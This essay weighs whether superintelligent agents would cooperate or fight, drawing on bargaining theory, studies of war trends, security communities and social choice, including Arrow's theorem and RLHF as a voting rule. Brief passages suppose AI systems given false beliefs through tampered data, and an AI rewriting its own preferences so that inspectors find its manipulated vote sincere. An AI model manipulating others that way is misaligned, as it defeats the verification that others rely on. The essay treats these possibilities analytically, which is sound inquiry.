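Some goods stay scarce however rich a society becomes. In *The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity*, the economist Fred Hirsch called goods positional if people value them, directly or indirectly, because they are scarce. No amount of growth can satisfy everyone's desire for distinction, exclusive access or leadership. If superintelligent agents cared about status rank, extra resources would not let all of them rank first.

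Other things are scarce because there is only one of them. Earth is the only planet where humans evolved, and a group that cares about that history might not be satisfied with a perfect copy. A civilization also has only one set of rules that apply to everyone. If some members want to ban the creation of minds that suffer and others oppose the ban, more galaxies would not settle the dispute, because the supporters want the ban to apply in all of them.

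Matter and energy would run short too if demand kept growing. A civilization can't spread faster than light, so the volume it has reached grows at most with the cube of time. Between its thousandth and two-thousandth year, that volume grows at most eightfold, while demand rising by 2 percent a year would grow about 400-million-fold. Vallstrom (2026), in *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, notes that reproduction and colonization can't stay exponential either, because every entity takes up space. The total matter and energy a civilization could ever reach is also limited, because the universe's expansion is carrying distant galaxies out of reach.

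Agents that copy themselves freely would therefore have to stop at some point. They could agree on a limit, but each might gain by making a few more copies than the others, so someone would have to watch for cheating. Hume objected to equal property on similar grounds. He argued that differences in skill and effort would soon make it unequal again, so keeping it equal would take close surveillance and severe punishment. He expected an authority with that much power to become a tyranny.

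### Wants that can be filled

Scarcity matters less to agents that need only a limited amount of resources. Suppose A and B are dividing some galaxies. If they fight, each has an even chance of winning, the war destroys a tenth of the galaxies, and the winner gets the rest. To an agent that values every galaxy equally, war is worth as much as a guaranteed 45 percent of the galaxies, so two such agents both prefer peace only if each gets more than 45 percent.

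Now suppose an agent with x galaxies has satisfied x/(x + 1) of everything it could want. One galaxy satisfies half its wants, and nine satisfy 90 percent. The table shows which shares are better than war for both sides.

| | 2 galaxies to divide | 200 galaxies to divide |
|---|---|---|
| Both value every galaxy equally | 45% to 55% | 45% to 55% |
| Both have wants that can be filled | 24% to 76% | 0.5% to 99.5% |

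With 200 galaxies to divide, agents whose wants can be filled would accept almost any division to avoid a war. They would also have less reason to make rigid demands. Suppose an agent could have half the galaxies for certain, or demand 95 percent and get nothing if the other side refused. An agent that values every galaxy equally would make the demand if it thought the other side was more than 53 percent likely to give in. An agent whose wants can be filled would need to be more than 99.5 percent sure that the other side would give in.

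Vallstrom cites studies in which people's satisfaction with life rises with the logarithm of their income, so each doubling of income adds about the same amount of satisfaction. He suggests that, for a similar reason, advanced civilizations may have no incentive to colonize whole galaxies. Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* attributes a related argument to the engineer Eric Drexler. Drexler argues that, for most people, making sure that AI brings abundance and that they get some share of it matters much more than getting a larger share.

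But not all wants can be fully satisfied. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), from the same research group, Forethought, lists several that might not be. Someone might value 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, collect galaxies for their own sake, or want bigger works of art than a rival has. As agents get richer, they will spend more of their resources on the wants that are slowest to be satisfied. These need not be generous. Forethought estimates that billionaires give away only about 6 percent of what their wealth could earn in a year, although they have long had everything they need.

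Agents with modest wants could leave the rest of the universe to agents that want all of it. This would avoid a war, but the ambitious agents would end up with nearly all the power, and the modest ones would have to rely on the ambitious agents' promises.

### Would angels need a government?

James Madison, one of the framers of the US Constitution, wrote that "If men were angels, no government would be necessary." The philosopher Gregory Kavka (1995), in *Why Even Morally Perfect People Would Need Government*, disagreed. By a government he meant a group that claims the sole right to use force and is strong enough to defend that claim. His argument goes roughly like this:

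1. Morally perfect people can still make mistakes, so they can honestly disagree about what is right.
2. They act on their moral views, so some of these disagreements turn into practical disputes.
3. Some of them will care about other moral principles more than about peaceful compromise, so discussion won't settle every dispute.
4. An "uncompromiser", who settles only on their own terms, will get their way against people who compromise.
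5. People tend to adopt whatever works, so uncompromisers will spread until they mostly face each other and their disputes fester.
6. A government can end these disputes by punishing those who defy a settlement, which also assures each side that the other will keep to it.

Good people can still have disputes. In *What Is Circumstantial About Justice?*, Estlund (2016) imagines several people who each have a parent dying of the same disease, with only one dose of the cure. None of them is at fault for wanting it. Rawls had written that an "association of saints" would have no disputes about justice, but Estlund points out that Rawls's saints all serve one clearly defined end, and morally perfect people might not.

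The spread of uncompromisers is less certain. Suppose a dispute is over something worth 10. Two compromisers get 5 each, and an uncompromiser takes all 10 from a compromiser. If two uncompromisers deadlock but still get 1 each, refusing to compromise always gives the better result, and uncompromisers take over. If the deadlock turns violent and each loses 10, uncompromisers stop spreading once they make up a third of the population, because they then meet each other often enough to lose their advantage.

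Kavka also considered "avengers", who cooperate with everyone except those who have cheated them. He modelled them on the biologist Richard Dawkins's "grudgers". He allowed that a population might alternate between avengers and uncompromisers over the very long run. Agents that could read each other's code would do better than avengers, because they could refuse to deal with an uncompromiser before it had wronged anyone. Refusing would help little against an uncompromiser strong enough to take what it wanted without a deal.

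Arbitration is an obvious alternative to government. The philosophers Brennan and Freiman argue that morally ideal people would live without a state, and they point out that baseball players and their teams already let a panel settle salary disputes. But Kavka argued that angels who value something more than keeping promises will either refuse to promise obedience to the panel or disobey when a ruling threatens what they value most. Anyone who forces them to obey is in effect a government.

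Brennan and Freiman reply that people who would rather fight than compromise aren't morally ideal, and that good people would be appalled to find that others needed a state to restrain them. This may be true of morally ideal people, but superintelligent agents needn't be good in that sense. Brennan and Freiman's better argument is that a government gives people who won't compromise something new to fight over, and the most zealous have the strongest motive to seize it. If zealots would peacefully accept losing an election, it is unclear why they wouldn't accept a vote with no state behind it, and if they wouldn't accept losing, the state has not ended the conflict.

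Brennan and Freiman admit that this argument is speculative. They break the tie in favour of anarchy because they think coercion needs special justification. That is a reason to prefer anarchy, but it doesn't show that anarchy would be peaceful.

Good agents might also fight because of a false belief that isn't their fault. *Is Democratic Authority Utopophobic?*, a post on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, describes a hypothetical villain who makes 95 percent of people believe that everyone else is a mass murderer who must be killed immediately. The post treats this as a bizarre exception, but it would be less bizarre among AI systems, because an attacker who tampered with their data might give many of them the same false belief at once.

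### Agreeing about the facts

Honest superintelligent agents should usually be able to resolve disagreements about facts. In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two agents can't "agree to disagree" if they start with the same prior (the probabilities they assign before seeing any evidence), update it by the rules of probability, and have common knowledge of each other's current estimates. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end. Their estimates must then be equal, even if they have seen different evidence.

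For example, suppose a hidden number is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3 or 4, and A and B are estimating the probability that it is 1 or 4. A has learned only whether the number is above 2, and B only whether it is 4. Each knows what kind of evidence the other has.

If the number is 1, A's estimate is 1/2 and B's is 1/3. B learns nothing from A's estimate, which would be 1/2 in either half. But A can infer from B's estimate that the number isn't 4. A then repeats its estimate of 1/2. If the number were in the upper half, A would now be sure it was 3 and would have changed its estimate to 0, so B can infer that the number is in the lower half. B changes its estimate to 1/2, and they now agree, although neither has told the other what it saw.

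This process could prevent a war that both sides expect to win, but only if they report their estimates honestly. Each side has a reason to exaggerate its strength. Systems from different developers might also start with different priors, and they could then disagree forever without making a mistake in their reasoning.

The theorem is also about beliefs, not aims. Two agents can agree exactly on how much fuel an asteroid contains and still both want all of it. It could settle a moral disagreement only if the moral question had a true answer and both agents started with the same probabilities for the possible answers.

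### Does intelligence lead to the same values?

Intelligence might not bring agents' aims together, though some people think it would. *The Superwisdom Thesis*, an essay on a web forum, argues that recognizing value is part of intelligence, so a system able to improve itself could not keep a destructive goal. Its evidence is that very different processes arrive at the same solutions, such as the hexagonal cells of a honeycomb, which divide an area with the least wall. But hexagons are just as efficient for storing ammunition or paperclips as for honey, so every clever agent might discover them and still want to store something different.

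The opposing view is Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Better reasoning can help an agent that wants paperclips make more of them without changing what it wants. The thesis is about what is possible, so most systems might still be trained to have similar goals, but they would share those goals because of how people trained them, not because they were intelligent.

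Forethought examines better arguments that people's values will converge, but still doubts that they will. People with very different worldviews already agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, but these are useful for almost any purpose, so the agreement may not last once technology can give people exactly what they value most. A person who values only pleasure might choose a life of unvarying bliss with hardly any preferences, which would seem nearly worthless to someone who values satisfying preferences. Forethought compares this to people who set off from the same place in slightly different directions and are close together after 10 metres but far apart after 100 miles.

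Moral views have also moved closer together over the past few centuries, possibly because people are discovering moral truths. But some of the change came from outside pressure. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until 1890, when its president, under pressure from the US government, announced a revelation against it. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Pressure from industrial economies that depend on human workers may have caused other changes, and that pressure might not last in a world run by AI.

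Superintelligent advisers could correct factual errors and bad logic, but Forethought argues that this might not be enough to give people the same values. If moral truths exist, they may be so strange that people aren't moved to act on them, or prefer not to learn them. If none exist, different minds have little reason to end up with the same values. Even two people who want as much pleasure as possible in the universe would have to agree on which experiences are best and what kind of brain or computer produces them most efficiently.

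Even if values converged, peace might not follow. Two agents that each came to care only about their own survival would have the same kind of goal, but pursuing it could bring them into conflict.

### Trade between moral views

Agents with different values can still gain by trading. In an example from Forethought, Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about preventing littering. If he starts recycling and she stops littering, both think the world is better.

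Deals between groups with different values could bring enormous gains on a cosmic scale. One group might only want to make the Milky Way a pleasant place to live, while another wants as much wellbeing as possible and so wants every galaxy it can get. Suppose there are 100 galaxies, and the second group would control only ten without a deal. The first group could agree to let it have 99, perhaps in return for help improving the Milky Way sooner. The second group's share would grow almost tenfold, and the first would give up nothing it cared about.

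Groups can also share resources if their values are compatible. If one group values bliss and another values wisdom, they could create beings that are both blissful and wise. If each group considers this 90 percent as good as using all the resources in its own way, both would do much better than if they split the resources in half.

Trade helps least when each side wants as much as possible of something very specific. In such cases, similar values can leave less room for a deal than very different ones. People who worship different gods agree that worship is important, but worshipping one god may be worthless to followers of another. Forethought suggests that either group might gain more from trading with an environmentalist than with the other.

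Agents with different values can also threaten each other in more ways, such as by threatening to mistreat animals that only the other side cares about. Many moral views give more weight to bad outcomes than to good ones. Forethought warns that on these views, most of the future's value could be lost even if agents used only a small fraction of their resources to carry out threats. A legal system might prevent this, but Forethought doubts that every group would agree to one or that it would be stable.

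### Agents that want conflict

The case for peace depends on agents disliking the damage conflict does, but a spiteful agent values another's loss for its own sake. Rawls set this possibility aside by assuming that rational people are not envious, meaning they would not accept a loss just so others had less too. He called this a special assumption, because an agent can be consistent and still be envious.

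Spite shrinks the bargaining range, the set of deals that both sides prefer to war. In the earlier example of a territory worth 100, A gets between 50 and 70 in those deals. If each side also counts half of what the other gets as a loss to itself, the range narrows to between about 57 and 63. If each counts all of it as a loss, each cares only about how far ahead it is, and the range disappears. Neither side then has a reason to avoid a war that costs both the same amount, because such a war leaves neither further behind its rival.

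An unforgiving agent wants to punish anyone who has wronged it, even when the punishment will deter nobody. The threat of retaliation can help keep the peace, but an agent that values retaliation for its own sake may keep fighting when both sides would otherwise be better off stopping. If two such agents disagree about who started a fight, each may think it is punishing the other.

Developers might accidentally create spiteful agents by selecting those that do best relative to others. Suppose an agent can give up 1 point to make one rival lose 3. If there are only two agents, it gains 2 points relative to its rival. In a group of 11, it lowers the average score of the other ten by only 0.3, so it loses 0.7 points relative to that average. Spite therefore helps an agent most in small groups, or when one action can harm many rivals at once. Training could similarly produce unforgiving agents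 if those that always retaliated did well because others learned to leave them alone.

Vallstrom expects evolution to favour cooperation instead, among AI systems as well as living things. He imagines a pair of cooperative hunter-gatherers and a pair of selfish ones, all about equally skilled. By luck, one member of each pair finds plenty of food and the other finds none. The lucky cooperator shares and loses little by it, because extra food is worth less to someone who already has plenty, and both survive. The lucky selfish one keeps everything, and its partner dies. When the luck turns, the cooperator gets help and the selfish one dies too.

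This explains well why sharing benefits agents that may need each other later. But a superintelligence with huge reserves might never need help from a weaker agent, and developers may select AI systems for winning contests rather than for surviving bad luck together. Whether selection favours spite or cooperation depends on what agents must do to be copied.

Vallstrom also argues that cooperation increases with wealth, citing experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to divide money and both get nothing if the other refuses. People reject unfair offers less often when there is more money to divide. But in a version where the proposer has all the power because the other person can't refuse, proposers give away a smaller share as the amount grows.

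## Do more capable people and societies fight less?

If greater intelligence leads to peace, some sign of it might already be visible among humans, because people differ in intelligence and societies have become far more capable over the past two centuries.

### Intelligence and cooperation in the laboratory

In *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2016), Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos gave university students a test of abstract reasoning. Two days later, the higher and lower scorers played the Prisoner's Dilemma in separate groups, without knowing how the researchers had sorted them. In each round, both players got 48 points if they both cooperated and 25 if they both defected. If only one defected, that player got 50 and the other got 12. After every round the game had a 75 percent chance of continuing, and when it ended each player started again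 with a new partner.

Both groups cooperated about equally often at first. By the end of the session, the higher scorers were cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time and the lower scorers about 40 percent. Most of this gap arose because lower scorers were more likely to defect for the extra 2 points after a round in which both players had cooperated, which provoked retaliation. The higher scorers were no more generous and, if anything, were quicker to punish a defection.

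When the chance of another round was only 50 percent, higher scorers also cooperated much less. Suppose a player must choose between always defecting and cooperating until the other player defects. With a 75 percent chance of continuing, cooperating gives the higher expected score if the other player is at least 16 percent likely to do the same. With a 50 percent chance, the threshold rises to 38 percent. In the last of these shorter games, about 60 percent of the higher scorers always defected. By then the two strategies earned almost the same number of points, so no individual had much reason to change. Yet two players who always defected could expect only 50 points each, compared with 96 each if both had cooperated.

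An earlier study, *Are smarter groups more cooperative?* (Jones, 2008), compared universities by pooling repeated Prisoner's Dilemma experiments from 1959 to 2003. Students cooperated 5 to 8 percent more often for every additional 100 points in their school's average score on the SAT, an American college entrance test. Schools with high scores differ from others in many ways, including wealth, so this is weaker evidence about intelligence than the Warwick experiment. Repetition also seems to be essential, because intelligence can reduce cooperation when players meet only once, according to *Intelligent people defect more in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma game*.

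Differences in ability within a group also affect cooperation. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2022), in *Intelligence, Errors and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, compared groups sorted by intelligence score with mixed groups. Mixing raised cooperation and earnings on average, because the lower scorers learned to cooperate. But the higher scorers earned less than they did when grouped together, and became less forgiving.

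Those players didn't know each other's scores. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues (2023) showed some players roughly how their partners had scored. This made them about 12 percentage points less likely to start by cooperating. Players who knew they had the higher score trusted their partners less, especially when the gap was large.

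The same researchers tried a game in which two players had to agree on one of two outcomes, or both got nothing. One outcome gave the first player 48 and the second 25, and the other reversed those payoffs. Higher scorers who could see their advantage insisted on their preferred outcome more often. They didn't get it more often, because more pairs failed to agree, and their partners ended up worse off. When the smaller payoff was only 12, knowing the scores no longer did significant harm.

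These experiments support the idea that intelligence helps equals keep cooperating when they expect to meet again. They are much weaker evidence about war. The players were students competing for small sums, and none of them could grow stronger or take a partner's winnings. The experimenters also enforced the rules, so the players cooperated under an authority that nobody could challenge.

### Has violence declined?

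The psychologist Steven Pinker used Jones's result in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) as part of a larger argument that nearly every kind of violence has declined over the long run. By his estimate, violence caused about 15 percent of deaths in prehistoric societies without a state, compared with about 3 percent in the twentieth century, even counting genocides and man-made famines. Homicide rates in western Europe fell by a factor of 10 to 50 after the late Middle Ages. The great powers have not fought a war directly against each other since the Korean War, and battle deaths per person worldwide fell steeply between the 1940s and the early 2000s.

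Pinker argues that violence has declined partly because of an "escalator of reason", in which people who think more abstractly come to see violence as a problem to solve rather than a contest to win. This resembles the dath ilani view of war. But he also gives much of the credit to states that stopped their subjects from feuding, which is evidence for peace through hierarchy.

The figures for prehistory are disputed. The anthropologist Brian Ferguson argued that Pinker's list of burial sites over-represents violent places. The evidence for the fall in European homicide is much stronger because it covers a very large number of separate killings. Trends in war deaths are harder to judge because a few wars account for most of them.

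The answer can also depend on whether deaths are counted in absolute numbers or relative to world population. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) gives middle estimates of 13 million deaths for the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China and 73 million for the Second World War. Scaled to the world population of 2015, these become about 390 million and 230 million, which makes the rebellion deadlier than the war. But the rebellion's true toll could be a tenth of the usual estimate, because much of the evidence comes from tax censuses, and the rebellion may have left fewer officials to count people.

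Deaths per head are the right measure of one person's risk of dying in a war, but they are less suitable for judging whether states have become more peaceful. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) points out that world population has grown so fast that dividing war deaths by it nearly always produces a decline, even if wars are as frequent and deadly as ever. There is little evidence that wars grow in proportion to population.

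Cirillo and Taleb studied the sizes of 565 conflicts since the year 1 and the gaps between the largest. Conflicts that killed at least 5 million people began about 93 years apart on average. If such conflicts occur at random, more than half of the gaps between them should last at least 60 years, so six decades without one is weak evidence of change. Scaling for population shortens the average gap to 35 years, but about 18 percent of gaps should still last at least 60 years. Cirillo and Taleb present their results as contradicting the claim that violence has declined, but they also concede that the data are not evidence for or against a structural change in violence.

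Clauset looked only at wars between states. He used the start date and number of battle deaths for each of 95 wars from 1823 to 2003, and called a war large if it caused at least 26,625 battle deaths.

| Period | Large wars | Average years per large war |
|---|---|---|
| 1823–1939 | 19 | 6.2 |
| 1914–1939 (part of the above) | 10 | 2.7 |
| 1940–2003 | 5 | 12.8 |

The apparent progress in the last row could be luck. Clauset simulated histories in which the causes of war never changed, keeping the real starting dates and drawing each war's size at random from the historical sizes. About 62 percent of these histories contained a period at least as long and as peaceful as 1940–2003. At the postwar rate of large wars, the peace would have to last about another century to be statistically distinguishable from luck.

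Luck can last this long because the death tolls of wars vary so much. Among the larger wars, those at least ten times as deadly are only about 3.4 times as rare, so one war can kill more people than dozens of others combined. In Clauset's model, the chance of a war at least as deadly as the Second World War is 43 percent in any century.

The political scientist Bear Braumoeller used another measure in *Only the Dead* (2019), dividing the number of times states used force against each other by the number of pairs of states that had a realistic opportunity to fight. He found no steady decline in this rate over two centuries, although it dropped after the Cold War. He also found no tendency for the wars that did start to become less deadly over time.

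Pinker could still be right about war. A test with only 95 wars could easily miss a real improvement, and *Decline of war or end of positive check? (2020)* cites other statistical work that finds a decreasing trend. But given this evidence, we can't be confident that humanity has outgrown large wars.

### The latest figures

Armed conflict has worsened in recent years. According to the Uppsala Conflict Data Program's latest annual summary (*UCDP*, 2026), states took part in 65 armed conflicts in 2025, more than in any other year since the records began in 1946. Thirteen were wars, with at least 1,000 battle-related deaths each. Organized violence of all kinds killed about 244,600 people, including at least 94,700 in the war between Russia and Ukraine and about 76,500 in attacks on civilians, mostly in Sudan.

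Eight of the conflicts were between states, also a record, up from two in 2023. India and Pakistan, which both have nuclear weapons, fought each other, as did Iran and Israel. The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) also lists clashes between Thailand and Cambodia. In *Conflict Trends*, a PRIO report, Rustad (2026) counts about 153,000 battle deaths in conflicts involving a state and finds that the past five years had more such deaths than the previous twenty combined.

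The 153,000 battle deaths amount to about 1.9 per 100,000 people, compared with more than 20 in 1950, during the Korean War. The 65 conflicts don't show that the world is as violent as it was in the middle of the twentieth century, because there are far more states now than in 1946 and a conflict with only 25 deaths counts towards the total. But the death rate was below 1 when Pinker was writing, and it has risen since, while technology has continued to improve.

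### Peace without a common ruler

The best human evidence for the claim comes from countries that have stopped preparing for war with each other. In *Political Community and the North Atlantic Area* (1957), the political scientist Karl Deutsch and his colleagues called such a group a security community. Its members are confident that they will settle their disputes without fighting. Some security communities, like the United States, share a government. Others are pluralistic, meaning their members keep separate governments. Deutsch's team concluded from historical cases that pluralistic communities were easier to establish and preserve.

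The Nordic countries illustrate this. Denmark and Sweden fought each other repeatedly for centuries, most recently in 1813–14, after which Sweden's king also became king of Norway. When Norway's parliament dissolved the union in 1905, both countries mobilized troops, but negotiators agreed on a peaceful separation, a neutral zone along the border and arbitration of most future disputes. Norway and Sweden have been at peace ever since, and they got along better without a shared king, who had been part of the dispute.

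Serious disagreements continued. Sweden wanted the Åland Islands, whose people speak Swedish, but accepted a League of Nations decision in 1921 that left them with Finland. Norway occupied part of eastern Greenland in 1931. An international court ruled for Denmark two years later, and Norway gave up its claim even though the court had no army to enforce the ruling.

Deutsch's team identified three conditions for a pluralistic community: compatible political values, the ability to respond to each other's needs without violence, and the ability to predict each other's behaviour. Superintelligent agents that could read each other's code might predict each other far better than Norway and Sweden could. But they might also have much less in common, and being able to predict each other would not make their values compatible.

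Other explanations for the Nordic peace are only partly convincing. A shared alliance can't be the main cause, because Denmark, Norway and Iceland joined NATO in 1949 but Finland and Sweden stayed out until 2023 and 2024. Trade and free movement strengthened the community after the Second World War, when peace was already well established. Democracy probably helped sustain the peace, but the wars between Denmark and Sweden ended when both still had powerful kings.

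American troops and guarantees explain more of the peace between France and Germany after 1945, because they gave each country less reason to fear the other. The Nordic countries had no outside protector in 1905, but having much larger neighbours in Russia and Germany gave them a reason not to weaken themselves by fighting each other. A superintelligent civilization with no outsiders to fear would lack that incentive.

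The Nordic example is better evidence for peace without a common ruler than for life without hierarchy. Each country had a government that could command its own soldiers and make its citizens respect a settlement. Norway's government could give up its claim to eastern Greenland without persuading every Norwegian who wanted the territory. A community of millions of separate agents would need some other way to stop a few of them from restarting a dispute that the rest had settled.

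Such a peace also depends on expectations that a stronger member can upset. In January 2025 US president-elect Donald Trump declined to rule out using military force to gain control of Greenland. Denmark had been an American ally for more than 75 years, but it could not have defended the island against the United States.

### From human societies to superintelligence

Countries that live in peace tend to be rich, democratic and well governed as well as technologically advanced, so we can't tell from their record how much capability contributed. Some highly capable states have been peaceful only towards their equals. For example, the European powers were often at peace with each other while they conquered colonies.

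Clauset's data come closer to testing capability itself. Between 1823 and 2003, science, medicine, communications and education improved enormously, but wars between states kept starting at about the same rate, and the mix of small and large wars stayed about the same. If capability alone strongly tended to prevent war, there should be some sign of it in these data. Clauset calls this stability a mystery and suggests that Europe's growing peace may have offset more frequent wars elsewhere. Alternatively, progress may have made states better at both negotiating and fighting.

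Nuclear weapons may explain much of the peace between great powers since 1945, because they make war so destructive. But this peace depends on neither side being able to destroy the other's weapons in a first strike. Superintelligent agents might find a way to do that. They might also fear war less than humans do if they could store copies of themselves out of an enemy's reach.

Deterrence can also make wars rarer but worse. Suppose one civilization has a war every two years, each killing 10,000 people, while another has one war a century that kills 20 million. The second has a fiftieth as many wars but 40 times as many deaths. After decades of peace, its members could reasonably believe that they had become too intelligent to fight.

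## Can equals make collective decisions without a ruler?

Even a peaceful community may need to make decisions that apply to everyone, such as how many copies of itself each member may make or how to reply to another civilization. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives a smaller example, in which three bears share one pot of porridge and have to agree on its temperature. Without a ruler to choose for them, equals need a social choice rule, a procedure that turns members' preferences into one collective decision. Every such rule has flaws that more intelligence would not necessarily remove.

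### Majorities that go in circles

Suppose three agents share a star and must decide whether to use it for an archive, a beacon or a computer.

| | Favourite | Middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | archive | beacon | computer |
| Agent 2 | beacon | computer | archive |
| Agent 3 | computer | archive | beacon |

Three agents must choose between an archive, a beacon and a computer. Agents 1 and 3 prefer the archive to the beacon, agents 1 and 2 prefer the beacon to the computer, and agents 2 and 3 prefer the computer to the archive. Whatever they choose, a majority would rather have something else. The French mathematician Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. Better reasoning would not break the cycle, because each agent's preferences are already consistent.

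If three agents ranked three options at random, only 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings (about 6 percent) would produce a cycle. Cycles become more common as the number of options grows.

Cycles can't occur if an odd number of members judge the options along a single scale, and each likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. Suppose Papa bear wants his porridge hot, Mama bear wants it cold, and Baby bear wants it warm. Warm porridge beats both alternatives by two votes to one. The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that under these conditions the favourite of the median voter, the one in the middle of the scale, always wins. There is some evidence that discussion moves people's preferences closer to this pattern, and superintelligent agents could discuss a question very thoroughly. But if the bears must also agree on how much salt to add, the options no longer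 lie on a single scale, and cycles become possible again.

### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any rule could avoid such problems. The rules he studied take each member's ranking of the options and produce a collective ranking. He wanted a rule to meet five conditions:

1. It works whatever rankings the members have.
2. It always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
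3. If every member prefers one option to another, the collective ranking does too.
4. The collective order of two options depends only on how the members rank those two. This condition is called independence of irrelevant alternatives.
5. No member is a "dictator", whose preference between any two options always becomes the collective one, whatever the others want.

Arrow proved that no rule can meet all five if there are more than two options.

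The rankings in the star example help explain why. A group is decisive if the collective ranking follows its members whenever they all agree. Under a rule that respects unanimity, the whole community is decisive. Any decisive group with more than one member can be split into two parts, P and Q. Suppose everyone in P has agent 1's ranking, everyone in Q has agent 2's, and anyone outside the group has agent 3's. P and Q both prefer the beacon to the computer, so the collective ranking must put the beacon above the computer.

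If it also puts the archive above the computer, P has prevailed against everyone else, since only P ranks them that way. If it doesn't, the archive must rank below the beacon, and Q has prevailed against everyone else, since only Q prefers the beacon to the archive. By independence, the part that prevailed would still prevail on those two options however anyone ranked the third. A short further argument extends this to every pair of options. Every decisive group with more than one member therefore contains a smaller decisive group. Repeating the split eventually leaves a single decisive member, who is the dictator.

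This dictator is defined by a formal property of the voting rule and need not give orders. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Zelig, who sits on a committee of three and always adopts the preferences of whoever is next to him. Under majority voting he is always on the winning side, which makes him a dictator by Arrow's definition, although he only follows others. The example depends on limiting which preferences can occur. If members can have any preferences, a dictator would prevail over everyone else, but a community can avoid this by giving up another of Arrow's conditions.

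Many organizations make collective decisions with the Borda count, which gives each option points for its position on every member's list. It violates Arrow's independence condition, because moving one option up or down a list changes the points of others. Arrow's theorem therefore allows a community of equals to decide without hierarchy, as long as it accepts some imperfection in how it decides.

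### Would readable minds help?

Arrow's rules use only rankings, because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. Agents that can read each other's code might also know how strongly each of them cares. Suppose the three agents have these utilities:

| | Archive | Beacon | Computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Agent 2 | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Agent 3 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
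| Total | 15 | 19 | 12 |

The beacon has the highest total, so the cycle is gone. But the totals depend on the choice of units, just as Harsanyi's sum did. Tripling agent 3's utilities would change the totals to 25, 19 and 32, so the computer would win. The economist Amartya Sen proved that knowing the strength of each member's preferences doesn't avoid Arrow's result unless those strengths can also be compared between members.

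Comparisons of members' welfare don't have to be complete. Applying a rule that favours the worst-off member only requires knowing who is worst off, and *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) describes how the available rules depend on which comparisons a community accepts. Members could also grade each option on a shared scale from "excellent" to "terrible" and choose the one with the highest median grade. Median grading can satisfy versions of all Arrow's conditions, and late in life Arrow acknowledged that grades allow possibilities his theorem left out. But a similar impossibility returns if members have very different standards for what counts as "good". Reading another agent's code might reveal its standards, but not whose standards the group should use.

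AI developers already face a version of this problem. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers from a language model, and developers train a second model, called a reward model, to score answers in line with those judgments. They then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that an idealized reward model ranks answers exactly as a Borda count would. Developers are therefore choosing a voting rule, which *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) calls "the hidden ballot in the loss function", even if they think they are only measuring what people want.

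A reward model trained on one comparison from each person can't distinguish a population that hardly cares from one that is bitterly divided, because both split evenly. The difference matters for fairness. Suppose one answer is worth 2 to everyone, while another is worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but a rule that multiplies people's utilities would choose the first, since 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1. Halpern and colleagues cite proofs that, under mild conditions, two comparisons from each person provide enough information to apply such a rule. So learning even a little more about people's preferences could make more rules possible.

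Unlike the idealized reward model, real ones must fit every judgment with one limited set of parameters, so some simple models can rank one answer above another that everyone prefers. Researchers are looking for training rules that prevent such failures, as in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026). A superintelligence summarizing the wishes of billions of people might face the same difficulty, even if its intentions were good.

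Copying proposals or voters can also change the result of a vote. Suppose three members prefer A to B and two prefer B to A, so A wins. Someone then proposes B2, which is almost identical to B but which everyone likes slightly less. If members rank all three proposals, giving 2 points to their first choice and 1 to their second, A gets 6 points and B gets 7, so B now wins although nobody has changed their mind. Agents that can write a thousand similar proposals in a second would need a voting rule that near-copies can't sway. They would also have to decide whether a mind that makes a thousand copies of itself gets one vote or a thousand.

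### Can members gain by lying?

A voting rule that produces sensible results from honest votes may still reward dishonest ones. Suppose two members rank four options in the order B, A, C, D and a third ranks them A, B, C, D. Under a Borda count, which gives 4 points for first place, 3 for second, 2 for third and 1 for last, B gets 11 points and A gets 10. If the third member dishonestly ranks B last, B falls to 9 and A wins.

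The others might expect this and move A to the bottom of their own lists, leaving C and D in the middle. Then C ties with B on 9 points, although all three members prefer both A and B to C. Jean-Charles de Borda, the eighteenth-century mathematician after whom the method is named, reportedly answered this kind of objection by saying that his scheme was intended for honest people.

Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that any rule that picks a single winner from ranked ballots, without using chance, has at least one of three defects. Some member can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences, one member always gets their favourite of the possible outcomes, or only one or two outcomes are ever possible.

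Superintelligence could make strategic voting a bigger or smaller problem. Human voters often don't know enough about how others will vote to gain by lying about their own preferences, while superintelligent agents might predict each other's votes well. But if the agents could also verify each other's preferences, they could read the rankings directly from each other's code, leaving no opportunity to lie.

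An agent might then change its preferences instead, as Miller and colleagues suggested an AI might do to get a better bargain. The supporter of A could edit itself to hate B, and inspectors would find its ranking sincere. To prevent this, the community would need evidence of what each member wanted before learning of the vote.

Another way to keep members honest is to draw one ballot at random and adopt its top choice. Nobody can gain by lying, because a ballot matters only if it is drawn, and then its owner gets whatever option it ranks first. But a random draw can miss a compromise that everyone would prefer to the draw. Suppose two members each value their own favourite at 10, the other's favourite at 0 and a compromise at 9. The draw gives each an expected utility of 5, while the compromise would give each 9.

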